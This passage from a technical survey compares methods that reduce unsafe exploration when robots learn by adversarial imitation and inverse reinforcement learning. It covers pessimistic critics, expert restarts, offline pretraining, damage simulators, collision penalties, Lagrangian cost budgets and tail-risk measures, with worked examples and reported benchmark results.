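*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a tree of decisions to show why inverse reinforcement learning explores far more than imitation requires. As a similar example, suppose the robot passes ten junctions on its way to the charging dock, each with a left and a right turn, and the operator always turned left. There are 1,024 possible routes, and each extra junction doubles that number. Even if the learned reward is high along the operator's route and low everywhere else, a standard reinforcement learner still has to try the other routes to find out that their reward is low. If one route in fifty ends at a staircase, a full search takes the robot down the stairs about twenty times.

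A low reward doesn't prevent this, because the learner chooses actions by their value, the discounted total of current and future rewards. The reward network can score a right turn before the robot makes it, but that score doesn't show where the corridor leads, and a low reward now could come before higher ones later. The critic's estimate of an untried turn's value starts out arbitrary. If it is too high, the robot takes the turn, and the critic corrects the estimate using the rewards that follow.

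Wu and colleagues therefore apply pessimism to the value function. They take the idea from offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed dataset and so cannot correct an overestimate by acting. In the version they analyse, the critic chooses its value function Q to minimise

E_D[Q(s,π(s)) − Q(s,a)] + β · E_D[(Q(s,a) − target)²],

where D is the dataset, a is the recorded action, β is a weight, and the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the policy. The first term lowers the value of the policy's own actions relative to the recorded ones. The second keeps Q consistent with the recorded transitions. For a turn that nobody has made, the second term has no data to hold the value up, so the first pushes it down. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the right turn gets the lowest possible value, −1/(1 − γ) = −100, and the robot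 goes left at every junction without having tried the alternative.

This assumption is reasonable in adversarial imitation because training selects a reward that favours the expert over the learner. But it applies to safe and dangerous places alike. An unexplored storeroom gets the same −100 as the staircase, so a pessimistic robot would be slow to find another way if a crate blocked the operator's route. In practice, a neural network generalises from left turns to right ones, so its estimates will not be uniformly low.

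### Expert data in the learner's updates

The simplest way to shorten the search is to put the operator's drives into the replay buffer, the store of past transitions on which the learner trains. The robot still collects its own data, and the algorithm labels every stored transition with the latest reward, but the critic sees transitions with high rewards from the start. Wu and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking tasks with 16 demonstrations each. The learner reached 90% of the expert's return after 140, 299, 207 and 165 iterations of 5,000 environment steps each. Without the expert data, it reached that level on only one task, after 331 iterations instead of 299. The improvement is not guaranteed, and the tree argument still applies because nothing lowers the value of the untried turns.

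Their own algorithm, HyIRL, adds the pessimism. It starts with a buffer that holds only the demonstrations and trains a policy on them with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. It then updates the reward to separate the expert from the learner's policies so far, runs the new policy in the environment, adds the resulting data to the buffer and repeats. The first policy to control the robot has therefore already trained on the operator's demonstrations. The data it collects later include the learner's own mistakes and recoveries, which a purely offline method would lack.

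The table shows how many iterations passed before the learner held 90% of the expert's performance for five iterations in a row. SAC is the standard algorithm with expert data in its buffer, and the other four are offline algorithms used inside HyIRL.

| Algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
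| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

Fourteen of the sixteen combinations beat SAC, some by a wide margin, but the other two were slower than SAC on HalfCheetah. Each figure averages only three or four runs. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, HyIRL with CQL reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for behaviour cloning and 21% for SAC.

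Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the search without explicit pessimism, which they consider brittle in practice. At each round, the adversary can place a high reward on a distant branch of the tree, and a learner that looks for the best policy under that reward has to search for the branch. By the time the learner finds it, the adversary may have changed the reward. Ren and colleagues prove that this search is unnecessary because the learner only has to do as well as the expert on average across the sequence of rewards, even if better policies exist for each one.

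HyPE alternates a small reward update with rounds of policy training on a mixture of the learner's data and the expert's. With M rounds per reward update, the bound on the learner's shortfall is a term of order T²/√M, where T is the horizon, plus a term that vanishes as the reward updates continue. Halving the first term takes four times as many rounds per reward update. The proof needs strong assumptions about the environment and what the critic can represent. On simulated walking tasks with randomly disturbed actions, HyPE reached high returns in fewer steps than standard adversarial imitation. On a large AntMaze, it did worse than behaviour cloning, although every earlier interactive method scored zero there.

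HyPE has a safety drawback that its sample counts do not reflect. It gives the critic good examples but does not lower the values of untried actions, so the robot can still turn towards the staircase if the critic overestimates the value of that turn. Pessimism directly counters this error by lowering the values of untried actions.

### Restarting from the expert's states

Another way to avoid searching the whole building is to start the robot partway along the operator's route. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) develops two algorithms from this idea. MMDP trains a separate policy for each time step, working backwards from the last. To train each policy, it places the learner at a state from that step of a demonstration, has it take a random action and finishes the episode with the policies already trained for later steps.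 NRMM trains a single policy for all steps. It restarts the learner at a randomly chosen time in a demonstration, has it take one random action and follows the current policy to the end.

In the worst case, the number of interactions that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning needs grows as |A|^T, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of steps. With restarts, each iteration needs on the order of T³|A|²/ε² interactions, times a logarithmic factor, to bring the training error down to ε. For four actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, |A|^T is about 1.1 trillion and T³|A|²/ε² is 12.8 million, which is still far more interactions than anyone would run on a physical robot.

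The drawback is that the final policy's shortfall can grow as T², the same rate as the worst case for cloning. Restarting still teaches the learner something that cloning can't. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows, in which the expert always stays in the middle row and only the bottom one is bad. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips downwards. A cloned policy goes straight at the first step, as the expert did, and can then slip into the bottom row. MMDP's rollouts include the slip, so its policy learns to move up a row first, where a slip does no harm. It learns to keep this margin, which the expert didn't need, only because some of its rollouts end in the bottom row.

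FILTER, their practical algorithm, mixes restarts with ordinary starts. With 25 demonstrations per task, it found good policies in fewer interactions than a strengthened version of GAIL on four of five tasks. Restarting half the time worked best for walking, and restarting every time worked best in the maze. The maze results are less certain, because Ren and colleagues report that the strongest of them also used expert data in the policy updates, and that FILTER scored zero in Ren and colleagues' own maze experiment.

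### Pretraining offline and fine-tuning online

Adversarial training can start from a cloned policy, but Orsini and colleagues found that the policy's performance usually drops when training begins. In *OLLIE*, Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024) found the same drop with several more recent offline methods and traced it to the untrained discriminator. The drop disappeared when they ran the pretrained policy for more than 100 episodes and trained the discriminator on the results before fine-tuning, but on a physical robot those episodes would themselves be risky.

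OLLIE obtains a matching discriminator from recorded data alone. It starts with a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of imperfect ones. A preliminary classifier estimates d(s,a), the probability that a pair came from the expert set as opposed to the combined data. The algorithm then computes a weight y(s,a), the ratio between how often the best imitating policy would visit the pair and how often it occurs in the combined data. Cloning the combined data with these weights gives the policy. The same two quantities give the discriminator,

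D(s,a) = d / (d + (1 − d)·y).

If a pair is three times as common in the expert set as in the combined data, d is 0.75. If the policy also visits the pair three times as often as it appears in the combined data, y is 3 and D is 0.5, so the discriminator can't distinguish the policy from the expert on that pair. If y is only 1, D rises to 0.75 and the reward encourages more visits. Fine-tuning then uses ordinary GAIL.

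Yue and colleagues tested OLLIE on more than 20 simulated tasks, including walking, a robotic hand and manipulation from camera images. Fine-tuning often reached the expert's level within ten episodes, and it succeeded on two image-based tasks where GAIL from scratch failed. Ten walking episodes take at most 10,000 steps, compared with the 25 million that GAIL can need. The theory covers only the starting point, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that GAIL's sample inefficiency and instability can return during fine-tuning. The starting policy can also be poor. On the robotic hand, its normalised scores ranged from 29 to 68, where 100 conventionally marks expert performance, so the hand could still drop objects often in the first real episodes.

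### From fewer steps to fewer accidents

All these reductions are in steps, iterations or episodes. The expected number of accidents is the number of steps times the average accident rate per step, so a method that needs a sixth of the steps still causes more accidents if its accident rate is more than six times as high.

Pretraining should usually lower the rate of falls. An untrained policy fell in about 94 of its first 100 crossings of the ten-step ledge described earlier. If a pretrained policy falls in one crossing in ten and needs ten episodes of fine-tuning, the expected total is one fall, as long as fine-tuning does not make the policy worse. HyIRL has a similar advantage because it trains on the demonstrations before its first rollout. HyPE starts with whatever policy the designer supplies, so if that policy is random, it will fall as often at first as the untrained policy did.

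Restarts can raise or lower the rate of falls. Suppose an untrained robot starts each episode at a random one of the ledge's ten steps instead of always at the first. It falls in about 72 of 100 episodes instead of 94, because many episodes now begin near the far side. About nine of those falls happen at the tenth step, up from two, so the discriminator learns about late hazards sooner, which helps the finished policy.

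But in NRMM as Swamy and colleagues describe it, every restart begins with a random action, and on the ledge a quarter of those actions cause a fatal fall. An ordinary learner stops falling once its policy is reliable, whereas NRMM keeps falling in a quarter of its episodes however good its policy is, for as long as it collects data this way. If MMDP uses 100 rollouts for each of the ten steps, it will fall about 250 times even if every later policy is perfect.

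A restart also requires someone to put the robot in the starting state. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to backflip, which nobody can place in mid-air halfway through a flip. The wheeled robot is easier to position, but its state includes its speed. If the operator drove through a narrow gap quickly and safely, restarting there at the same speed may put a novice policy in a situation it cannot handle. The guarantee depends on starting states that cover where the expert goes, so restarting only from places far from any crate would remove the help where the learner needs it most.

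### Exploring in a simulator

In a simulator, a program can place the robot in any state and repair it after every fall. The learner does not act in the real world during training, so it cannot cause damage there. The remaining question is what the policy does once it controls a real robot, as in the car trials of Vishwakarma and colleagues.

A policy can fail after the transfer because the simulated wheels grip better than the real ones or the simulated camera is less noisy. It can also do harm that was present in the simulator but that nobody measured. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, address this second problem with software that adds damage to two existing simulators of household robots. Each object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100 and loses some of it through excessive force, extreme temperature or contact with liquid. For force, the loss at each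 time step is

damage = Λ · max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − E, 0).

F∥ is the contact force along the object's acceleration, as in a knock, and F⊥ is the remaining force, as in a squeeze. The weights α and β set how much each force counts, E is the load the object can bear, and Λ is how quickly damage builds up beyond that load. With α = β = 1, E = 50 and Λ = 0.5, a load of 40 does no damage and a load of 70 removes 10 points of health. A user has to set these values for each object, and the formula only approximates how objects break.

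Balaji and colleagues used this measure to compare how often policies completed a task with how often they completed it safely. GR00T, a general-purpose robot policy from Nvidia, opened a microwave door in 92% of simulated trials but did so without damage in only 4%. An imitation policy trained on all the demonstrations for wiping a countertop completed the task in every trial and did so safely in 35%. The demonstrations contributed to the unsafe behavior. They were safer when human operators could see each object's health while controlling the robot, and when a filter removed every episode in which any object's health fell below 95.

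They then moved two versions of the policy to a real robot arm, which had to put a cereal box on a shelf and pour water into a cup near a laptop. Each version made 20 attempts across the two tasks.

| Training demonstrations | Task completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected without health feedback | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Filtered by object health | 75% | 65% | 15% |

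The unfiltered policy completed nearly as many tasks, so an ordinary success rate would have hidden almost all of the difference. Twenty attempts is a small sample, and Balaji and colleagues judged safety by visible outcomes such as toppled bottles and spilled water. Their policies learned by supervised imitation, without a discriminator, but the result also applies to adversarial imitation in a simulator, where a discriminator that receives only positions and actions may classify a motion as expert even if it presses too hard on the shelf. A damage model would record the loss of health in every training episode and could also supply a penalty. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a penalty raised safe completion on a simulated plate-placing task from almost 0 to over 80%.

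### Exploring in a learned model

Where no good simulator exists, the learner can build one from its own data. In 2016, Baram and colleagues did this for adversarial imitation by training a forward model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Their algorithm uses this model to calculate how a change in the policy would alter the discriminator's output several steps later. This makes better use of each rollout, but the robot still runs a new trajectory in every cycle. As the policy changes, the forward model also has to adapt to states that were rare in its earlier data.

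HyPER, the second algorithm of Ren and colleagues, searches for a policy inside a learned model. In each iteration, the robot collects a batch of real rollouts, and the algorithm fits the model to these rollouts and the demonstrations. It then improves the policy inside the model, restarting it from expert states. Nobody has to place the real robot in those states, and the random actions and falls that go with restarts happen only in the model. On the walking tasks, Ren and colleagues ran HyPER for 150,000 real steps and the model-free methods for a million. In the large maze, HyPER matched behaviour cloning with roughly a tenth of the interaction that HyPE needed with restarts in the real environment.

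The initial policy still collects the first batch of real rollouts. If that policy is random, the ledge is no less dangerous during that batch, so a cautious designer would start with a cloned policy or ask the operator to collect the first data.

Model error is the larger concern. The operator's drives contain no collisions, so a model fitted to them has little basis for predicting what happens when a wheel catches a crate. It might predict that the robot slides past the corner and rejoins the operator's path. Policy training favors actions that the model predicts will lead to high reward, so it will tend to find that shortcut, and the real robot then hits the crate. Data from the collision corrects the model, so the robot is still learning by trial and error, but with fewer trials.

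The bound for HyPER accounts for this problem with the term 2√ε_M·T², where ε_M is the average model error and T is the number of steps. For a 100-step task with an error of only 0.0001, the term is 200, the largest gap possible when each reward lies between −1 and 1. The guarantee is therefore not useful for long tasks unless the model is extraordinarily accurate, although HyPER's measured results are much better than the worst case. Ren and colleagues mention concurrent work in which Kolev and others train several models and add a penalty where their predictions disagree. This discourages the policy from relying on the model where its predictions are uncertain, and would probably steer the robot away from the crate's corner.

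### Learning only from recordings

Fully offline imitation removes the learner's own accidents from training altogether. What it can learn about danger then depends on what the recordings contain.

Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE* (2023), use recordings of things going wrong. Their learner has a small set of demonstrations that someone has labelled as undesirable, for instance because they violate a safety constraint, and a large unlabelled set that mixes good and bad behaviour. An obvious approach would be to train a policy to be as different as possible from the bad examples. But the usual measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has no upper limit, so the optimisation can run off to infinity. SafeDICE instead subtracts the bad behaviour from the mixture. If a fraction α of the unlabelled data is bad, then

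ρ_good = (ρ_unlabelled − α·ρ_bad) / (1 − α),

where each ρ is an occupancy measure. The difficulty is that nobody knows α. The example below has three kinds of driving and a true α of 0.2, and the algorithm has data only for the last two columns.

| Behaviour | Good drivers | Bad drivers | Unlabelled mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going round the crates | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Passing between them | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
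| Scraping along one | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

SafeDICE sets α to the smallest ratio of the unlabelled column to the bad one. The ratios are 5, 1 and 0.2, so α is 0.2, and the subtraction recovers the first column exactly. The recovery is exact because good drivers never scrape, so all the scraping in the mixture comes from bad ones. If good drivers scrape occasionally, the estimate of α is slightly too high and the algorithm removes all the scraping, including theirs. Jang and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the good drivers' occupancy measure is at most ε/(1 + ε), where ε is an upper bound on the smallest ratio of good to bad visits. If good drivers scrape 1% of the time and bad ones 50%, ε is 0.02 and the error is at most about 2%.

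Subtraction is better than avoiding everything in the bad recordings. Bad drivers pass between the crates as often as good ones, so a learner that avoided everything bad drivers did would needlessly give up that route. After the subtraction, SafeDICE solves a single convex problem to find a weight for each recorded transition, then uses those weights to train a policy by behavior cloning.

SafeDICE also avoids some unsafe exploration by calculating α instead of tuning it. Designers tune the settings of many offline methods by training several policies and running each one to see which works best. On a real robot, those runs are unsafe exploration, which is partly why Jang and colleagues reject two competing methods for real-world use. They report that, in simulated tests on two safety benchmarks, SafeDICE met cost limits better than the baselines without losing task performance.

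The subtraction depends on the mixture having only two components. Real recordings will probably also include drivers who are careless only when hurried, or who brush a crate but never scrape one. *OSIL* (2026) uses unlabelled recordings of varying cost, again with a limited set of undesirable examples. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran argue that it is often practical to collect such examples even when it is impractical to specify an accurate cost for every step. Jang and colleagues point to the recorders of crashed cars as a source. These data are worth using because the accidents have already happened, but crashing robots on purpose to get labelled examples would only move the damage to an earlier stage.

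*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) does not require recordings labelled as unsafe. It uses demonstrations from a cautious operator, who may be slow, demonstrations from a fast operator, who may break safety rules, and unlabelled data that show how the environment responds. The policy matches the fast operator as closely as it can while using only state-action pairs that the cautious operator also used at some point. It may use those pairs more or less often than the cautious operator did, because matching the cautious operator's occupancy measure would also copy the slowness.

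Seo and colleagues prove that a policy that satisfies this constraint exactly will, with high probability, never enter the unsafe region. In practice, the learner has to estimate the permitted set with a classifier, and a classification mistake can admit an unsafe action. Seo and colleagues also assume that some policy can do the task using only pairs that both operators used. They trained a navigation policy for a real mobile robot directly from recordings of human remote control, so no partly trained policy had to drive the robot. They report that DexDICE substantially outperformed the other methods they tested.

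Offline learners still cannot correct their errors during training. SafeDICE ends with a form of cloning, so its small errors can compound. If no recording shows the robot half a metre off course, an offline learner cannot find out whether its response there is safe. OLLIE's online phase can supply that experience, but only by letting the robot go off course.

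## Putting safety in the objective: penalties, cost budgets and tail risk

A learner that corrects its mistakes by acting will make some of them in the real world. The adversarial reward discourages a harmful mistake only after the discriminator has learned that the expert doesn't make it. A designer who can detect harm directly, for example with a robot's bumper sensor, can add a penalty to the objective, so that hitting a crate lowers the policy's reward from the first batch of episodes. The robot usually still has to hit a crate to receive the penalty, so changing the objective can reduce collisions during training but cannot rule out the early ones.

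### Fixed penalties

The simplest change subtracts a fixed amount w for every violation:

r(s,a) = −log(1 − D(s,a)) − w·c(s,a),

where c is 1 if the step violates a safety condition and 0 otherwise. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, used penalties of this kind in a method they call reward-augmented imitation learning. They wanted models of human drivers that were realistic enough for testing self-driving software. In their simulator, one shared policy drives 100 cars at once through scenes recorded on a Californian highway, for 20 seconds at ten decisions a second. A car receives a penalty R for hitting another car or leaving the road, and R/2 for braking harder than 3 m/s². If it does several of these at once, only the largest penalty counts.

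They also tried a smoother version, in which the penalty for leaving the road starts half a metre before the edge and rises linearly to R, and the penalty for braking starts at 2 m/s². This version is more useful for safety during training, because a car can learn that the edge is bad without driving over it. The penalty for collisions was abrupt in both versions.

The finished policies collided, left the road and braked hard less often than policies trained with the same multi-car version of GAIL without penalties. They also imitated the recorded human drivers more closely, especially with the smoother penalties. The number of lane changes and the gaps between cars also moved closer to human values, although no penalty targeted them. These results are for the best of three policies trained at each setting and exclude collisions during training, which were harmless because they were simulated.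 In a later driving comparison, reward-augmented policies still crashed.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that training still converges when the policy is forbidden from entering a set of unsafe state-action pairs. The convergence argument still holds because the occupancy measures that avoid the set form a convex region. The proof assumes an ideal discriminator and an absolute ban, but the algorithm uses a finite penalty, so a policy can still gain by entering the unsafe set if the imitation reward is high enough.

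### Why the weight is hard to choose

Suppose the robot earns 60 units of discriminator reward per episode for driving between the crates, 50 for driving round them and 5 for staying where it is. An unskilled policy hits a crate in 50% of its attempts to go between them and in 20% of its attempts to go round. With practice, these rates fall to 10% and 0.1%. The table shows the expected reward per episode after the penalty.

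| Penalty w | Between, unskilled | Round, unskilled | Between, practised | Round, practised | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 40 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| 200 | −40 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 5 |
| 1,000 | −440 | −150 | −40 | 49 | 5 |

With a penalty of 50, the practised robot drives between the crates and hits one in every tenth episode, because the extra imitation reward exceeds the expected collision penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, a practised robot would drive round the crates, but an unskilled robot would get the most reward by not moving. It would then get no more practice, so it may never become skilled enough to get more reward by driving. A penalty of 200 avoids both problems here, but the designer would need to know the collision rates in advance to calculate it.

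The imitation reward also changes during training, which makes a fixed penalty weight harder to set than in ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward per step is 0.22 when D is 0.2 and 0.69 when D is 0.5, so early in training a collision cancels the reward from about three times as many steps as it does later. The right weight also depends on the reward formula. With the ln D reward described earlier, crashing at step 10 gave a total reward of −16 and surviving gave −161, so the crash penalty would have to exceed 145 to make survival the better option.

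Bhattacharyya and colleagues searched values of R between 0 and 5,000 and chose 2,000 for the abrupt penalties and 1,000 for the smoother ones. These values do not carry over to other problems, because their critic's scores have no fixed scale. The search also requires training a new set of policies for each value. On a physical robot, each value that was too low would cause more collisions.

Researchers who combine imitation with reinforcement learning without adversarial training face the same choice. *Physics-informed Imitative Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Driving* (2024) uses penalties of 2 for leaving the road and 10 for a collision, because a collision is usually much worse. Its imitation reward is much smaller than the collision penalty. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) instead relies mostly on imitation for guidance and uses the reward only for safety. Its penalty grows as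 the car gets closer to another vehicle, reaching 0.6 at 40 centimetres and 1 on contact.

Even with penalties in place, policies can behave unsafely early in training. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023), which treats collisions and off-road driving as infractions, reports that in the early phases of training the policy drove off the road very early and very severely. Its training procedure ends an episode at the first infraction, partly because the cars could not recover. This saves simulation time, but it would not prevent the first infraction on a real road.

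### Crashes as negative demonstrations

A penalty for a collision applies only after the robot has collided. If someone already has recordings of crashes, the reward can fall as the robot approaches a similar state. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *MixGAIL*, add a bonus for being closer to the expert's states than to the states in these negative demonstrations:

r = −log(1 − D(s,a)) + b·g(d_E) / (g(d_E) + g(d_N)).

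Here d_E is the root-mean-square distance from the current state to all the expert's states, d_N is the same distance to all the negative states, and b is a weight. The function g(x) = (1 + x/α)^(−(α+1)/2) decreases with distance, and α controls how sharply. The fraction is above 0.5 if the state is closer to the expert's data and below 0.5 if it is closer to the crashes.

Their example is a driver who reaches a corner for the first time and doesn't slow down. The discriminator has no data from the learner at that corner, so it may not give a low score. The new term can, because the negative demonstrations include cars crashing in corners at high speed. It can therefore help with hazards the discriminator hasn't seen, as long as the negative demonstrations include them.

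The distance measure is cruder than the example suggests. A state's mean squared distance to a set of points equals its squared distance to the set's average plus the set's variance. The bonus therefore depends only on how far the car is from the average expert state and from the average crash. Suppose a corridor runs from −1 to 1, the expert drives along 0, and half the recorded crashes are at each wall. The average crash is then at 0, where the expert drives. With α = 1, the fraction is 0.67 in the middle and 0.55 at either wall, so even a car touching the wall counts as closer to the expert than to the crashes. The bonus is only 0.12b per step higher in the middle than at the wall. More measurements, such as speed, could separate the two sets better.

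Lee and colleagues also reduce b as training proceeds, because the discriminator becomes more accurate and a large bonus then interferes with it. In a racing simulator, MixGAIL took 2.65 million steps on average to reach 95% of the expert's performance, compared with 3.66 million for GAIL and 3.38 million for MixGAIL with b held constant. Both methods trained on about 49,000 recorded state-action pairs, but half of MixGAIL's came from crashes or skids, so the negative data replaced expert data instead of adding to it.

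Lee and colleagues then trained a physical model car to steer itself round a walled course using laser distance measurements. MixGAIL and GAIL both started from a cloned policy. MixGAIL reached 95% of the expert's performance after about 73,000 steps and finished at 97%, while GAIL levelled off at about 80%. Lee and colleagues suggest that MixGAIL's results varied less because the new term kept the car away from unsafe regions that GAIL explored. That is plausible, but they measured progress along the course, not collisions, and ran each method only four times.

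Collecting the negative demonstrations was also unsafe. For the model car, they came from an undertrained GAIL policy that hit the walls before reaching the goal. Any total of training damage should include those collisions.

### A budget instead of a weight

A designer often knows an acceptable amount of harm better than a suitable penalty for it. For instance, an operator might tolerate 25 unsafe steps per episode but have no idea how many units of discriminator reward an unsafe step should cost. A Lagrange multiplier lets the algorithm find that price. The game becomes

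min over π, max over D and λ ≥ 0: E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] + E_E[log D(s,a)] + λ(J_C(π) − d) − βH(π).

J_C(π) is the policy's expected cost per episode and d is the budget. λ is now the multiplier, and β is the weight on the policy's entropy. If a policy exceeds the budget, the maximisation over λ can raise the objective without limit, so no such policy can be a solution. If its expected cost is below d, the best λ is zero, which leaves the ordinary GAIL objective. A solution is a saddle point, where no change to the policy alone lowers the objective and no change to D or λ alone raises it.

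The policy cannot wait for λ to reach its best value, so the algorithm updates everything in turn. After each batch of episodes, it improves the discriminator, updates the policy to increase the imitation reward minus λ times the cost, and then sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size and J_C is now the average cost of the latest episodes. The price of an unsafe step rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under.

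This update responds slowly when η is small. Suppose η is 0.01, the budget d is 25 and the robot incurs a cost of 75 per episode. Then λ rises by 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 in each iteration. If the robot's behaviour changes only when λ reaches 5, the change takes ten iterations. At 20 episodes per iteration, the robot completes 200 episodes at 50 units over budget, accumulating 10,000 units of excess cost before it starts to drive more carefully.

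A more reckless robot would reach the same total excess in fewer episodes. Since λ starts at zero and grows in proportion to the accumulated excess, it reaches 5 when the average excess per episode, summed over iterations, reaches 5/0.01 = 500. With a robot that has a cost of 525 per episode, λ would reach 5 after one iteration, and the 20 episodes in that iteration would again exceed the budget by a total of 10,000 units. The total excess depends on η, the number of episodes per iteration and the value of λ at which the robot changes its behaviour.

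The same sum limits the average cost over a long training run. If λ is still 5 after 1,000 iterations, the average excess over the run is at most 5/(0.01 × 1,000) = 0.5 per episode. This limit is useful for battery wear, where lighter use later can make up for early overuse, but much less useful for collisions, because careful driving in the last hundred iterations does not repair a robot that broke in the first ten.

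Raising η to 0.1 would cut the initial excess to 1,000 units, but λ could then overshoot. If the policy needs five iterations to respond, λ climbs to 25. If the robot then stops moving and incurs no cost, λ falls by 2.5 per iteration and takes another eight iterations to return to 5. Starting with λ at 5 avoids the wait for it to rise, but the designer then has to guess the right value, as with a fixed penalty. Neither change helps a policy that has never encountered the hazard. The algorithm estimates future cost with a second critic, which also learns from violations.

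### Known budgets and budgets taken from the expert

In *Prescribed Safety Performance Imitation Learning from A Single Expert Dataset* (2023), Cheng and colleagues introduced Lagrangian GAIL (LGAIL), which uses a cost budget set by the designer. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that can measure the cost but isn't given the limit. They set the limit, d, to the expert's average cost over the demonstrations. This would suit an electric delivery vehicle that has a working battery thermometer but no information about which temperatures are safe. Both methods need a cost signal, and inferring the form of an unknown constraint is a separate problem.

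Shao and colleagues propose three algorithms. CCIL uses the multiplier as described above, but adjusts λ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to recent gradients, so the size of the excess affects each step less than in the simple formula. MALM also tunes λ on the 30% of each batch that it keeps out of the policy update. CVAG has no multiplier. It updates the policy to increase the imitation reward if the latest episodes are within budget, and only to reduce cost otherwise. In the example with a cost of 75, CVAG would start reducing the cost after the first batch instead of the tenth, but it would not train the policy on the task until the cost was back within budget.

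They tested these algorithms on twelve simulated tasks. Six are Safety Gym navigation tasks, in which a robot must reach a goal or press a button in a cluttered space and incurs a cost of 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction. The other six are standard movement tasks to which they added costs for speed, large actions or contact forces. Each learner had ten demonstrations from an expert trained with a cost constraint. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of the expert's reward that each algorithm recovered, and the second is how far its cost per episode exceeded the expert's. Both figures are averages over the last 100 training iterations of five runs.

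| Task | Expert's reward and cost | GAIL | LGAIL | CCIL | MALM | CVAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8, 51.1 | 95%, 7.3 | 95%, 9.0 | 94%, 9.6 | 95%, 0 | 87%, 0 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7, 45.2 | 74%, 20.6 | 72%, 7.3 | 76%, 1.5 | 67%, 0 | 61%, 0 |
| CarButton1 | 11.8, 196.6 | 61%, 18.0 | 59%, 13.3 | 58%, 1.3 | 52%, 13.3 | 42%, 0 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 4.6, 57.9 | 45%, 15.0 | 25%, 0 | 36%, 0 | 29%, 0 | 33%, 2.0 |
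| HalfCheetah | 4,133, 547.5 | 95%, 392.1 | 52%, 1.1 | 44%, 0 | 81%, 0 | 53%, 0 |
| Humanoid | 1,745, 206.6 | 123%, 73.5 | 86%, 0 | 95%, 0 | 96%, 2.9 | 82%, 0 |

GAIL exceeded the expert's cost on all twelve tasks. CVAG had no reported excess on seven tasks, MALM on six, CCIL on five and LGAIL on four. Shao and colleagues consider MALM the best compromise between reward and cost. Meeting the cost limit usually reduced the reward, and on HalfCheetah CCIL recovered less than half as much reward as GAIL. Behaviour cloning, which involves no exploration, had no reported excess on five tasks. On PointGoal1 it recovered 81% of the expert's reward, so a designer who cared mainly about damage during training could reasonably use it there. On HalfCheetah, however, it exceeded the expert's cost by 393.

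Shao and colleagues also plotted the cost rate over training. GAIL had the highest rate in most tasks, and LGAIL often had higher costs during training than their own methods. This is evidence that including cost in the objective can reduce harm while the policy is still learning. But the policies exceeded the limit before they learned to stay within it, and the limit itself allowed some violations.

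That allowance comes from the expert, so a less careful expert gives the learner a larger budget. On CarGoal1, the expert has an unsafe interaction in about 45 steps per episode, and a learner that does the same has an excess of zero. The budget is also an estimate from only ten demonstrations. On CarButton1, the expert's cost was 196.6 with a spread of 25.4. If that spread is a standard deviation, the average has a standard error of about 8, so a different ten demonstrations could easily have moved the limit by that much.

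### Can LGAIL learn safety from unsafe demonstrations?

As Shao and colleagues describe it, LGAIL uses a cost limit below the cost of the lowest-cost demonstration. Every demonstration therefore exceeds the limit, yet LGAIL is claimed to learn a safe policy from them. Ordinary GAIL could not do this even with perfect training, because a perfect copy of the expert would also exceed the limit.

The claim is reasonable in principle, because the cost signal tells the learner which steps are unsafe and the demonstrations don't. Suppose every demonstration contains at least 50 unsafe steps and the budget allows 45. The learner has to replace at least five of the expert's unsafe steps with safe ones. If the expert sometimes took a safer path through the same gap, the learner can take that path more often and still resemble the expert. But if every demonstration scrapes the same crate, the discriminator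 gives a low score to any route around it, and the cost signal shows only that scraping is unsafe. The learner then has to find a safe route by trial and error. Learning from unsafe demonstrations may therefore require more exploration near the hazard than learning from safe ones.

The evidence from Shao and colleagues is mixed. They set LGAIL's limit at 90% of the lowest demonstration cost, but measured its excess against the expert's average cost, which is higher. LGAIL still had some excess on eight of the twelve tasks, so at least some of its runs exceeded its own limit by more than the table shows. On the other four tasks, it recovered between 14% and 86% of the expert's reward. A competing group ran these tests, and LGAIL might have done better with different settings. Still, the results show that including a limit in the objective does not guarantee that the trained policy will respect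 it. LGAIL also needs a working cost signal, so it can learn from demonstrations known to be unsafe but cannot discover by itself what made them unsafe.

### Looking at the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost over the worst episodes, can differ between policies that have the same expected cost and therefore meet the same budget on it. Suppose one policy costs 10 in each of ten episodes, while another costs 1 in nine episodes and 91 in the tenth. Both average 10, but the 90% CVaR, which covers the worst tenth of episodes, is 10 for the first policy and 91 for the second.

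An algorithm can compute CVaR without sorting the episodes, using

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of {ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α)},

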